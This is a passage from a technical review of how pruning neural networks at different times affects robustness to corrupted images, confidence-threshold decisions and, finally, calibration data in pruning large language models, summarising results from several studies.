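The differences are small enough for chance to matter. Kim reports no spread for corruption accuracy, but three groups of dense networks, which appear to share a training recipe and a corruption test, averaged 72.42%, 71.75% and 72.24%. If the dense networks from the 50% comparison had been the reference at 80%, one-shot pruning would have scored slightly higher than dense training. All the methods share one set of dense references, so a set that scored high by chance would make every pruned network look worse.

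The ranking by AUROC is no steadier. At 80% sparsity, one-shot pruning and SNIP produced the pruned networks that were best at detecting foreign images. At 50%, their networks were the worst of the pruned ones, with AUROCs of 0.8542 and 0.8538, compared with 0.8630 for the ticket and 0.8688 for the dense reference. The foreign images come from SVHN, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, but nine of the ten STL-10 classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so confidently recognising an STL-10 aeroplane lowers a network's AUROC.

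The staged recipe failed because of its training settings. In a companion experiment, Kim used a lower learning rate, 0.01, to fine-tune the staged networks after pruning, and they recovered nearly all of the dense network's accuracy. This experiment also included RigL, which changed its mask 132 times over 200 epochs.

| Network, 80% sparse, lower fine-tuning rate | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | AUROC | Excess drop, points |
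|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reference | 94.66% | 72.24% | 0.8684 | – |
| One-shot | 94.52% | 71.05% | 0.8662 | 1.1 |
| Staged | 94.58% | 71.56% | 0.8663 | 0.6 |
| Lottery ticket | 94.50% | 71.32% | 0.8599 | 0.8 |
| RigL | 94.50% | 71.28% | 0.8614 | 0.8 |

With the lower fine-tuning rate, one-shot pruning went from the smallest excess drop to the largest. Its clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points and its corruption accuracy fell by 0.8. That could be noise, but it fits Diffenderfer's finding that retraining at a higher rate helps on corrupted images. Either way, choosing the fine-tuning rate by clean accuracy alone could favour the less robust network. RigL did no better than the lottery ticket, whose mask is fixed, so changing the mask during training brought no visible benefit under corruption at this sparsity.

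Results on other networks vary more. The next table gives clean and corruption accuracy at 80% sparsity. The CIFAR-10 rows cover four corruptions (Gaussian noise, shot noise, brightness and contrast), but the CIFAR-100 row covers only Gaussian noise.

| Network and data | Dense: clean, corrupted | One-shot: clean, corrupted | Lottery ticket: clean, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 94.86%, 67.75% | 94.74%, 68.12% | 94.79%, 68.29% |
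| WideResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 | 94.18%, 65.21% | 93.53%, 64.12% | 93.01%, 61.67% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.30%, 43.50% | 74.55%, 42.09% | 73.75%, 40.06% |

ResNet-34 had no excess drop under corruption with either method. WideResNet-28-2 is far smaller, with 1.47 million weights before pruning and 0.30 million after. Its lottery ticket had an excess drop of 2.4 points, compared with 0.4 for one-shot pruning. On CIFAR-100, the excess drop was 1.9 points for the ticket and 0.7 for one-shot pruning. The ticket's excess drop therefore seems to be largest when the network has little spare capacity, although these figures are again averages over three dense references.

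These results are compatible with Diffenderfer's gains from iterative pruning with rewinding. Kim's ticket uses a one-shot mask and resets the weights to their initial values, and the iterative version has only two rounds. Neither reproduces many rounds of pruning that keep the trained weights and repeat the full learning-rate schedule.

### One-shot and iterative pruning on clean images

In Kim's main comparison, one-shot and iterative pruning had nearly the same clean accuracy at 80% sparsity. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Janusz and colleagues found that one-shot pruning did better below about 80% sparsity and iterative pruning did better above it. Iterative pruning also did better on transformers.

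The length of retraining strongly influenced this result. Many earlier studies fixed it in advance, sometimes at a single epoch per round. Janusz and colleagues instead stopped when validation accuracy had not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, and kept the best version of the network. They set a longer patience for one-shot pruning than for each iterative round because one-shot pruning leaves more damage to repair. They also compared the methods on a ResNet with CIFAR-10, giving each method the same total number of retraining epochs. One-shot pruning did better up to 80% sparsity at every total number of epochs, and geometric pruning did better at higher sparsities. The advantage of iterative pruning at high sparsity therefore does not come only from extra training, at least on clean images.

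The criterion for choosing which weights to remove also matters. Some methods use second derivatives of the loss to estimate how much removing each weight will increase it. Those estimates hold only near the current weights, so they become unreliable when most of the network is removed at once. Iterative pruning can recompute them after each round, and was the safer choice for these methods at high sparsity.

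Janusz and colleagues also propose a hybrid that makes 60 to 80% of the intended cut in one step, retrains for a long time, and then removes the rest in small steps with short retraining. The hybrid did best at nearly all sparsities, but they tried up to about a dozen combinations of settings for each target sparsity, which gave it more chances to come out best. *How Many Does It Take to Prune a Network*, an earlier version of the study, already concluded that neither of the two standard methods is better in general.

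These experiments don't show which method is more reliable under shift, because they measured only accuracy and, for a small language model, prediction error, both on unshifted data. The patience rule could even hurt robustness, because it ends retraining once clean accuracy levels off, whether or not the network has regained its tolerance for noise.

### Random masks at higher sparsities

Kim tested a wider range of sparsities in a separate experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using five dense references. This experiment used only four types of corruption, two of them noise, so its scores on corrupted images are lower than those in the 80% comparison and cannot be compared with them. The dense network scored 94.62% on clean images and 65.71% on corrupted ones.

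| Sparsity | Lottery ticket: clean, corrupted | Global random mask: clean, corrupted | Excess drop in points, ticket and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.63%, 65.87% | 94.31%, 65.34% | −0.2, 0.1 |
| 80% | 94.46%, 64.14% | 93.56%, 62.95% | 1.4, 1.7 |
| 90% | 94.13%, 62.94% | 92.41%, 61.52% | 2.3, 2.0 |
| 95% | 93.38%, 61.52% | 90.98%, 59.05% | 3.0, 3.0 |

The random mask fell steadily behind the ticket, by about the same amount on clean and corrupted images. At 95% sparsity it trailed by 2.4 points on clean images and 2.5 on corrupted ones. The excess drop grew with sparsity for both masks and hardly differed between them. Random placement therefore lowered accuracy in general, without a further loss specific to corruption.

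Most of the clean accuracy lost by the global random mask was due to its layerwise ratios. At 95% sparsity, a random mask with the ticket's ratios reached 93.30%, almost the same as the ticket and 2.3 points above the global random mask. One-shot pruning, which keeps trained weights, reached 93.76%. The effect of the ratios is consistent with Liu's results on ImageNet, but Kim gives no corruption accuracy for the layerwise mask at 95%.

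The results differ for networks that start from pretrained weights. Kim pruned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained on a large image collection, and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At only 50% sparsity, magnitude-based tickets that started from the pretrained weights reached 97.94% accuracy, slightly above the dense network's 97.49%. The global random mask reached 87.50% and the layerwise one 81.69%. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the ticket reached 98.24%, while the random masks reached 57.56% and 51.26%. The random masks evidently lost most of the benefit of pretraining, and correct layerwise ratios did not help.

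### A fixed confidence threshold

Kim considers a system that passes low-confidence cases to a person, and sets the confidence threshold so that the dense network sends about 10% of validation images to review and accepts the rest. Kim then replaces the dense network with the pruned one, keeps the same threshold, and counts how many ordinary test images switch between acceptance and review.

Pruning can change which images are sent to review without changing accuracy, average confidence or the number of images sent. In an invented example with two images, labels with at least 80% confidence are accepted and the rest go to review. The dense network correctly labels a horse with 83% confidence and a ship with 77%, so only the ship goes to review. The pruned network gives the same labels, but with 77% confidence for the horse and 83% for the ship, so only the horse goes to review.

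In the comparisons with similar accuracy, lottery tickets changed 7 to 10% of decisions. On CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, the ticket changed 8.5% of decisions, although it chose a different label from the dense network for only 4.8% of images. If both networks send 10% of images to review, about 42 of every 100 reviewed images are replaced by others. On Imagenette, the ConvNeXt-Tiny ticket was more accurate than the dense network and still changed 9.7% of decisions.

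Kim proves that matching labels cannot rule this out. For any share of inputs between none and all, a second classifier can give every input the same label as the first but change the decision for exactly that share. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the second classifier can give the first classifier's top class 75% on every input that should go to review and 85% on every input that should be accepted, and divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes. This is a worst case, and it applies to any replacement, pruned or dense.

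A more informative result limits the number of changed decisions for a particular pair of networks. If $c_D$ and $c$ are the dense and pruned networks' confidences and $\tau$ is the threshold, then for any margin $\varepsilon$

$$P(\text{decision changes}) \le P\bigl(|c_D - \tau| \le \varepsilon\bigr) + P\bigl(|c - c_D| > \varepsilon\bigr).$$

An input's confidence can cross the threshold only if it started close to the threshold or shifted a lot. For example, if 6% of images lie within five points of the threshold and confidence shifts by more than five points on 3% of images, at most 9% of decisions change. Small shifts in confidence can therefore change many decisions when many inputs are near the threshold. Average calibration error cannot measure this effect, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

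The count does not distinguish between moving an image from accept to review, which adds work, and moving one from review to accept, which removes a check. Kim does not measure either effect, or how often decisions change on corrupted images.

Kim also combines the threshold results with calibration, detection, corruption accuracy and other measures into a single distance from the dense network. The scale of each measure depends on how much it varies among the other networks in the same experiment, which makes the distance hard to interpret. The 80% lottery ticket has a distance of 0.78 in the main comparison and 2.41 in the companion experiment, although its accuracy and share of changed decisions are nearly identical in the two. Choosing the pruned network with the smallest distance on validation data reduced the average distance from 0.78 to 0.70 in the main comparison, but slightly worsened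 corruption accuracy and the share of changed decisions.

### How much would a second dense network change?

Replacing a dense network with another dense one also changes some decisions, because training is random. The obvious control is to train a second dense network from a different seed and apply the first one's threshold to it. Kim's appendix does not include this control, and Kim acknowledges there that without it the study cannot separate the effect of sparsity from that of ordinary retraining.

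Other studies provide a partial substitute for label changes. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a dense ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 ten times. The networks averaged 93.97% accuracy, and pairs of them disagreed on an average of 5.72% of test images. Kim's ticket and its dense reference disagreed less, on 4.8%.

The ticket has an advantage because it starts from the same initial weights as the dense network. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found in a similar experiment with the smaller ResNet-32 that sharing initial weights reduced disagreement from about 8% to 6%. Also using the same data order still left 3.7% disagreement on graphics processors, whose calculations are not exactly repeatable. A fair dense control for the ticket might therefore disagree on somewhat fewer than 5.72% of images, close to the ticket's rate.

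Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) give another estimate in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They found that two dense ResNet-18 networks with different seeds disagree about as often as either one is wrong, or somewhat less. To see why, suppose that, on a group of images, 70% of training runs answer "cat" and 30% "dog", and that 70% of the images really are cats. Two runs then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, and a single run is wrong with the same probability. The two are equal whenever the runs' answers match the true frequencies like this. In the paper's experiments, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Kim's dense networks have an error rate of 5.5%, so they would disagree on 4.2 to 5.5% of images, a range that includes the ticket's 4.8%.

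Neither study counted threshold crossings, but Kim's results suggest that retraining causes many of them. The table gives the share of changed decisions for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 50% sparse | 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 7.22% | 6.92% |
| Lottery ticket | 8.29% | 8.47% |
| Ticket's mask, new random weights | 8.05% | 8.87% |
| Iterative | 8.40% | 9.02% |
| SNIP | 8.12% | 8.87% |
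| Random mask, ticket's layerwise ratios | 8.33% | 8.58% |
| Random mask, global | 8.49% | 9.98% |

Going from 50% to 80% sparsity removes more than half of the remaining weights, yet the figures for most methods rose by less than a percentage point. The increase would probably be larger if sparsity were the main cause. One-shot pruning, which keeps the trained weights and fine-tunes them briefly, changed the fewest decisions. With the lower fine-tuning rate, it changed 3.7% of decisions and 1.7% of labels, and the staged recipe changed 3.2% and 1.6%. These networks stayed much closer to their dense parent than an independently trained dense network probably would.

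The pattern did not hold for the pretrained networks on Imagenette, where one-shot pruning changed 11 to 12% of decisions and the tickets changed 8 to 10%. These tickets also start from pretrained weights, so both methods keep learned weights. For a system that depends on a fixed threshold, the amount and kind of retraining may matter as much as the number of weights removed.

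## Why does it matter when sparsity is imposed?

The timing of pruning determines what information can guide the choice of which weights to keep. In most studies, networks pruned at different times also differ in how long they train and whether their surviving weights start from random or trained values. The table shows which of these differences occur together. Its training lengths for edge-popup, one-shot pruning and iterative pruning come from Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained their dense networks once, for 100 or 160 epochs.

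| Procedure | Basis of the mask | Surviving weights | Training compared with dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | Chance | Random | About the same |
| SNIP | One batch of data and untrained weights | Random | About the same |
| RigL | Weights and gradients during training | Trained so far | About the same |
| Edge-popup | Scores learned throughout training | Random, never trained | 250 epochs |
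| One-shot, fine-tuning | Trained weights | Trained | 200 epochs |
| Iterative, learning-rate rewinding | Trained weights, ranked again each round | Trained | 2,084 epochs for 95% sparsity |

Iterative pruning uses the most information about trained weights and also trains by far the longest, so either could explain its lead over other methods. Layerwise ratios can also affect robustness, independently of timing. Diffenderfer and colleagues ran edge-popup and biprop both with uniform ratios and with a global ranking, choosing the masks at the same stage of training in both versions. The uniform versions reached the highest clean accuracy on every network, but the global versions did better on corrupted images at nearly every sparsity.

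### Does a later mask contain more useful information?

A fixed random mask contains no information about the data. Dynamic sparse training adds some by revising the mask as the network learns, and a mask from a trained network can reflect the whole training set. On clean images, this extra information clearly helps at high sparsity, where magnitude pruning after training outperforms SNIP.

Theory also suggests a limit to how sparse an early mask can be. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) analyses gradient descent after pruning at initialization. Below a certain sparsity, the training loss approaches zero and the network generalizes well, with a guarantee that improves as more weights are pruned. But there is also a high sparsity at which the training loss still approaches zero because the network memorizes noise, and test accuracy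 is no better than guessing. Low training loss therefore doesn't show that an early mask has kept the right connections. These results concern ordinary test data, not shifted data.

Hoffmann lowered corruption error by choosing the mask with augmented images, which is the best evidence that information in the mask affects robustness. Ordinary training images contain much less information about noise and blur, however, so a mask chosen at the end of training is not necessarily better for corrupted images than one chosen earlier. Kim found no consistent advantage on corrupted images for masks from trained networks over earlier ones, or for RigL's mask, which changes during training, over a lottery ticket's fixed one.

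Edge-popup uses the whole training set to choose among weights that never train. At 80% sparsity, its ResNet-18 was less accurate than the dense network on clean images but far more accurate on noisy ones. This is hard to explain if a better-informed mask simply keeps the connections most useful for the training task, because clean accuracy should then benefit first.

### Does longer training explain the gains?

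Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, studied why pruned networks are often more accurate than dense ones on ordinary test data. They used iterative pruning with learning-rate rewinding, the method that brought the broadest gains under corruption in Diffenderfer's tests. Their control was a dense network trained for the same number of steps as the pruned one, with the learning-rate schedule repeated the same number of times, but without pruning.

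On standard datasets, this extended dense training matched or beat the best pruned network. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the two procedures gave indistinguishable accuracy at every stage until less than about 1% of the weights remained. The improvement came from the additional training rather than from sparsity.

To see which examples this training helped, Jin and colleagues grouped the training images by a score called EL2N. It measures how wrong the network is about an image early in training:

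$$\text{EL2N}(x, y) = \lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2,$$

where $p(x)$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a one for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. If the network gives 90% to the labelled class and 10% to one other, the score is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.14$. If it gives 10% to the labelled class and 90% to the other, the score is 1.27. High-scoring images tend to cause large weight updates and therefore influence what the network learns about other images. At the sparsity with the best accuracy, pruning changed the loss on the top fifth of images 3.5 to 71 times as much as on the rest, mostly by lowering it.

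When pruned further, to 99.1% sparsity, VGG-16 still beat the dense network on test images, but its training loss was higher than the dense network's, especially on some of the influential images. Jin and colleagues suspected that a small fraction of the influential images had wrong or ambiguous labels, which a network is better off not learning. They tested this by randomly mislabeling between a few percent and 60% of the training images. Pruning then beat ordinary dense training on 11 of 13 combinations of network and noise level and matched it on the other two.

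Extended dense training did worse than pruning on nine of the 13. Jin and colleagues also trained narrower dense networks for the standard number of epochs, to reproduce the reduction in weights without the extra training. The table shows how much higher each alternative's test error was than the best pruned network's. Negative numbers mean the alternative did better.

| Network, with wrong labels in training | Extended dense training, points | Narrower dense network, points |
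|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0 to 2.6 | −4 to 0.4 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.4 to 14.5 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 3.6 to 34.2 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 0 to 4.8 | 0 to 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

With noisy labels, a small dense network got most of the benefit of pruning. The benefit came mainly from having fewer weights, regardless of when or how they were removed. But with the original labels, narrower networks did worse than pruned ones in four of five cases, because the narrower networks lacked the additional training.

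Liu's and Wu's studies both proposed that sparsity protects against corruption by acting as regularization. In Jin's ResNet-20 networks, however, the loss on wrongly labelled images rose above the dense network's only when fewer than about 10% of the weights remained, so reduced capacity is a doubtful explanation for gains at 10% or 40% sparsity. Longer training may have hidden a weaker effect at low sparsity, though, because it lowers training loss.

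Jin and colleagues also argue that pruning harms particular groups of examples only at relatively high sparsity. This is compatible with Hooker's finding that pruning hurts some classes more than others, because the studies differ in method. Jin and colleagues grouped examples by influence and measured the loss on training images, whereas Hooker compared classes on test images. Hooker's networks also had no repeated training cycles to offset the effect of lost weights.

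### Which shift studies matched the training budget?

Jin and colleagues measured only ordinary test error, so their control doesn't settle the question for shifted data. Studies of corrupted images differ greatly in how fairly they treat the dense network:

| Comparison | Training of the sparse network | Result on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Diffenderfer, learning-rate rewinding, ResNet-18 at 95% | 2,084 epochs, against 160 for dense | About two points better |
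| Liebenwein, learning-rate rewinding | Full schedule repeated after every pruning step | Mostly worse |
| Hooker, gradual pruning | One run that includes the pruning | Worse, chiefly under noise |
| Kim, lottery ticket and RigL at 80% | 200 epochs, as for dense | About one point worse |
| Wu, dynamic sparse training at 10% to 40% | Same number of epochs as dense | Slightly better |

None of these studies gave the dense network the repeated training cycles that iterative pruning receives. The largest gain comes from the comparison where training differed most, so the extra training may explain the gain, though this evidence does not prove it. Liebenwein's networks also had extra training and mostly did worse under corruption, so repeating the schedule is not enough by itself to produce a gain.

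In Diffenderfer's comparison at 95% sparsity, the pruned ResNet-18 gained 0.6 points on clean images and about two on corrupted ones. Jin's results make it likely that a dense network trained for 2,084 epochs would also gain on clean images, but whether it would match the larger gain on corrupted images is unknown. Retraining length does affect corruption accuracy in pruned networks, as the longer fine-tuning in Diffenderfer's staged experiment showed. Diffenderfer and colleagues repeated that experiment at 90% sparsity and with weight rewinding. Several pruning rounds helped again, but the added rounds again meant more training.

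Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence of a gain without extra training. Their table of settings lists equal epoch counts for sparse and dense training, and their operation counts support this. Training VGG-16 took $0.91 \times 10^{16}$ operations with RigL at 40% sparsity and $1.51 \times 10^{16}$ with dense training. The ratio is 60%, as expected if both networks trained for the same number of epochs. The gains were small, and something other than training length must explain them.

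### How networks respond to single frequencies

Noise has figured in many of the largest gains and losses, which led several groups to examine pruned networks by image frequency. Diffenderfer and colleagues used Fourier heatmaps, which show how badly a network copes with one frequency at a time. They made each heatmap as follows:

1. Choose one wave pattern $U_{ij}$ from the Fourier basis. A low-frequency pattern has a few broad stripes across the image, and a high-frequency one alternates almost from pixel to pixel.
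2. Add the pattern to every test image $X$, separately in each colour channel:

$$X_{ij} = X + r\,\varepsilon\,U_{ij},$$

where $r$ is randomly 1 or −1 and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. Diffenderfer and colleagues used strengths of 3, 4 and 6.

3. Measure the network's error rate on the altered images and record it as the colour of one point.
4. Repeat for the other patterns, placing the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map and the highest at its edges.

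Subtracting the dense network's map from a pruned network's map shows where pruning helped or hurt. At 80% sparsity on Conv8, a VGG-style network with eight convolutional layers, one-shot pruning with fine-tuning and gradual pruning increased error at more frequencies than the other methods, by ten points in some places. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding reduced error mildly to moderately across much of the map, and learning-rate rewinding did better in a few regions. Edge-popup and biprop reduced error at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 points. Some of their advantage remained at 95% sparsity.

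The 50-point reduction probably overstates the effect of choosing a mask. The dense Conv8 had a different training recipe from the pruned versions, including smaller batches, which could change how a network responds to stripes.

The heatmaps for ResNet-18 improved when Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned the network in several rounds instead of one. At 95% sparsity, learning-rate rewinding gave better results than weight rewinding, especially with the strongest waves. The maps describe robustness in more detail than an average over 15 corruptions, but they don't show whether a network makes fewer errors on striped images because of its mask, its weights or its training.

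### Removing frequencies from the test images

Wu and colleagues removed frequencies instead of adding them. They converted each test image to its Fourier spectrum, deleted either the high or the low frequencies, converted it back and measured accuracy. They repeated this with wider ranges of frequencies to plot accuracy against the amount removed. Images without high frequencies look blurred but remain recognizable to people, while those without low frequencies show little more than outlines.

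Wu and colleagues tested ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and EfficientNet-B0 on TinyImageNet, both at 50% sparsity, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 10%. Removing low frequencies hurt dense and dynamically sparse networks about equally, and more than removing high frequencies did. With high frequencies removed, the sparse networks were more accurate than the dense ones on all three datasets. They conclude that dynamic sparse training makes a network less reliant on fine detail and therefore less vulnerable to noise, which is rich in high frequencies.

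Wu and colleagues also point to aliasing, a distortion that arises when a network shrinks its internal images. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0. Keeping every second pixel leaves either all ones or all zeros, so fine stripes become a uniform area. Earlier studies they cite found that suppressing high frequencies reduces this distortion and improves robustness.

The explanation is plausible, but removing high frequencies is much like blurring, so better accuracy on filtered images is another example of robustness rather than independent evidence about its source. A network that depends less on fine detail should also do better on blurred images as well as noisy ones, but the gains in Wu's corruption tests were concentrated in noise. The filtering curves also include differences in clean accuracy, and the filtering test, too, lacked a network with a fixed mask.

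Wu and colleagues also mapped the remaining weights in one layer of ResNet-34. The missing weights clustered around particular input and output channels, as if training had largely disconnected some features. The dense network also had very small weights around certain channels, so the sparse network showed a stronger form of a pattern that dense training already produces. The maps don't show whether the disconnected features were sensitive to noise.

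Different pruning methods also help with corruptions at different frequencies. Edge-popup's gains were almost all on noise, while learning-rate rewinding gained most on blur. If reduced reliance on high frequencies explained both, their results should be more similar.

### When higher clean accuracy goes with lower accuracy on noise

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied which measurable properties of a network predict its accuracy under shift. They examined Conv8, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks pruned with the methods from Diffenderfer's study, at sparsities from 50% to 95%. For most methods and shifts, networks that were more accurate on clean images were also more accurate on shifted ones.

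Edge-popup and biprop did not follow this pattern. They improved robustness to high-frequency corruptions, and for some of these, networks with higher clean accuracy had lower corruption accuracy. Diffenderfer's ResNet-18 results suggest how this can happen. As edge-popup's sparsity rose from 80% to 95%, its clean accuracy rose slightly but it lost most of its advantage on noise. Choosing the sparsity by clean accuracy would therefore have selected the network that was worst on noise.

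Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call these methods "initialization lottery tickets", which makes them easy to confuse with pruning at initialization. The weights keep their initial values, but the mask comes from a long search over the training data, so the result is not evidence that SNIP or a fixed random mask would improve robustness to noise.

The study compared clean accuracy with several other predictors. One was the norm of the Jacobian, which measures how fast a network's outputs change as the pixels change. Others followed the network's predictions along a path between two test images $x_0$ and $x_1$. A Fourier transform separates each image into amplitudes, which give the strength of each frequency, and phases, which hold most of the information about edges and shapes. To build an amplitude path, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues kept the phases of $x_0$ and gradually replaced its low-frequency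 amplitudes:

$$a(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,a_0 + \lambda\,a_1, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The objects in $x_0$ stay recognizable along the whole path, so a robust network should keep the same prediction. On a phase path, the amplitudes stay fixed and the objects gradually become unrecognizable. Each path had 100 images, and there were 5,000 paths for CIFAR-10. One measure was how far along the path the network's prediction first changed. Another was how much of the variation in its predictions consisted of rapid fluctuations.

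No measure, including clean accuracy, predicted accuracy under corruption in every case. Rewound networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to be more accurate on mid-frequency corruptions, but the norm was rarely a good predictor elsewhere. The path measures were sometimes informative, particularly for edge-popup and biprop, but they did not explain most of the differences in accuracy under noise.

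The amplitude measures did much better for CLIP, a family of dense networks pretrained on a very large collection of images with text, often explaining at least 90% of the variation in accuracy under shift. Such pretraining and pruning may therefore improve robustness for different reasons. Even where a measure predicts well, the study shows only a correlation. Showing that the Jacobian norm affects robustness, for example, would require a training method that changes the norm.

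### Flat regions of the loss

Another candidate explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the trained weights. In a flat region, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, while in a sharp one they increase it quickly. Near a minimum, removing one weight $w_j$ raises the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_j\, w_j^2,$$

where $h_j$ is the curvature in that weight's direction. Removing a weight of 0.3 costs 0.09 where the curvature is 2 and 0.009 where it is 0.2. A dense network in a flat region should therefore survive pruning better.

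Flatness can also be linked to noisy inputs. If noise $\delta$ changes an input from $x$ to $x + \delta$, a first layer with weights $W$ responds as if the input were intact and the weights had changed:

$$W(x + \delta) = (W + \Delta)\,x, \qquad \Delta = \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

A network that tolerates changes to its weights might therefore tolerate noise. But the weight change $\Delta$ equivalent to the noise differs from image to image, whereas flatness concerns the same change applied to every image, so tolerance of weight changes doesn't guarantee tolerance of noise.

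Sharpness-aware training looks for flat regions directly. Instead of the loss at the current weights, it minimises the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_W \; \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \rho} L(W + \Delta).$$

Bair, Yin and colleagues (2024) combined this idea with pruning in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*. According to Wu and colleagues, the method makes the network more robust to corrupted images by guiding it toward flatter regions. Deliberately changing the training objective gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that flatness explains the effect of timing. That would require evidence that early and late pruning lead to regions of different flatness, and that the difference in robustness disappears when flatness is equal. Sharpness-aware training also usually computes two gradients per step, so the amount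 of computation can still differ from that of the reference.

Some evidence suggests that pruning itself affects flatness. Jin and colleagues cite *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff in Neural Network Pruning* (2020), which found that networks that lost more accuracy right after pruning tended to generalize better, and that larger drops led to flatter minima. Iterative pruning disturbs a trained network many times, while a mask fixed before training never does, so this could be one reason timing matters. However, the finding concerns ordinary test data rather than shifted data, and iterative pruning also involves repeated retraining, which could itself explain a difference.

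### Connections between layers

Magnitude pruning judges each weight by itself, although its usefulness depends on the units it connects. Wisell and Yasaei Sekeh (2024), in *Ghost-Connect Net*, propose choosing the mask by how strongly neighbouring layers interact. Their method works on a trained network:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the average output of every channel.
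2. For each pair of channels in consecutive layers, compute the correlation between their outputs across the images.
3. Build a companion network of the same shape, with the absolute correlations in place of the weights, and prune it.
4. Remove the corresponding connections from the original network and fine-tune it for ten epochs.

Hybrid versions use the correlations in only part of the network and an ordinary pruning score in the rest. The experiments compare each hybrid with the ordinary score alone, at the same sparsity and with the same fine-tuning, so training length and timing don't vary and only the basis for choosing the mask differs. The ordinary scores include weight magnitude and versions of SNIP and SynFlow, which are normally applied before training but here are applied after it.

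Wisell and Yasaei Sekeh altered the test images in three ways: changed colours with rotation, noise with blur, and changed lighting with hidden patches. On CIFAR-10 at 20% sparsity, the version that uses correlations in the last quarter of the network beat the ordinary score in 18 of 30 comparisons on shifted images. The differences ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.8, and most were below half a point. With three runs per result and no reported spread, the result is barely distinguishable from no effect, although the paper describes a strong boost on two of the three shifts.

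The tests are also weak measures of robustness. Under changed lighting with hidden patches, every network scored between 12% and 15% on ten classes, barely above guessing. The comparison omits the dense network's accuracy on shifted images, so it can't show whether pruning caused any loss that a better mask might have prevented.

Pruning by correlation throughout the network worked badly at high sparsity. At 80% sparsity, a ResNet-18 pruned this way reached only 57.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90.9% for magnitude pruning. One likely reason is that all nine weights of a 3×3 filter between two channels receive the same correlation, so the method tends to remove entire filters. It also ignores the trained values of those weights. Restricting it to the last quarter of the network restored clean accuracy to 91.1%, but accuracy on all three shifts stayed within half a percentage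 point of that of magnitude pruning.

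## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

The image classifiers that did best on corrupted data after pruning were retrained for many epochs. Large language models are rarely retrained after pruning, because training them takes too much computing time to repeat. Hong, Duan and colleagues point out in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that training the two smallest Llama 2 models took about half a million GPU hours, whereas compressing a model with 13 billion weights to 4 bits takes half an hour on one GPU. Thirteen rounds of iterative pruning, as in Diffenderfer's experiments, would take about thirteen times as long as the original training.

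Developers usually prune a language model in one step after training, then either leave the remaining weights unchanged or adjust them with a quick calculation. They also prune less, typically to 50% sparsity, compared with 80% to 95% in many of the image experiments.

### Choosing weights from a small sample of text

Without retraining, removing the smallest weights is risky, since a small weight matters a lot if its input signals are strong. SparseGPT and Wanda, two widely used methods, take those signals into account. They run a little text through the trained model and record the inputs $X$ that reach each layer. The aim is to replace the layer's weights $W$ with sparse weights $\hat W$ that give almost the same output on that text:

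$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lVert WX - \hat W X \rVert_2^2.$$

The text is called calibration data, a term unrelated to the calibration of confidence. According to *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023), the usual sample is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), or 262,144 tokens in total. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, about 7.6 million times as many.

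Wanda gives the weight $w_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score

$$|w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the calibration tokens. It removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose two weights are 0.5 and 0.2, and their inputs have norms of 1 and 4. The scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so Wanda removes the larger weight. On a different text the norms might be 3 and 1. The scores would then be 1.5 and 0.2, and Wanda would remove the other weight.

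SparseGPT works through the columns of the weight matrix, using second derivatives of the layer's error to choose which weights to remove, and then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. If the two inputs in the example were always equal in the calibration text, SparseGPT could remove the 0.2 weight and raise the 0.5 weight to 0.7 without changing the output. But on a text where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the output would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. The calibration text can therefore affect both the mask and the values of the surviving weights. Even a text that resembles the dense model's training data can be a distribution shift for the pruned model if the calibration sample contained nothing like it.

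### Calibrating on one text and testing on another

Williams and Aletras drew ten samples of calibration data from each of five sources and used them to compress nine models. They pruned with the 2:4 pattern, which removes two of every four consecutive weights, a structure that graphics processors can exploit. The table shows average accuracy on ten language tasks, none of which supplied calibration data.

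| Calibration source | SparseGPT, LLaMA-7B | SparseGPT, Vicuna-7B | Wanda, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (filtered web text) | 53.9% | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| News articles | 52.5% | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| RedPajama (mostly web text) | 53.3% | 55.5% | 52.7% |
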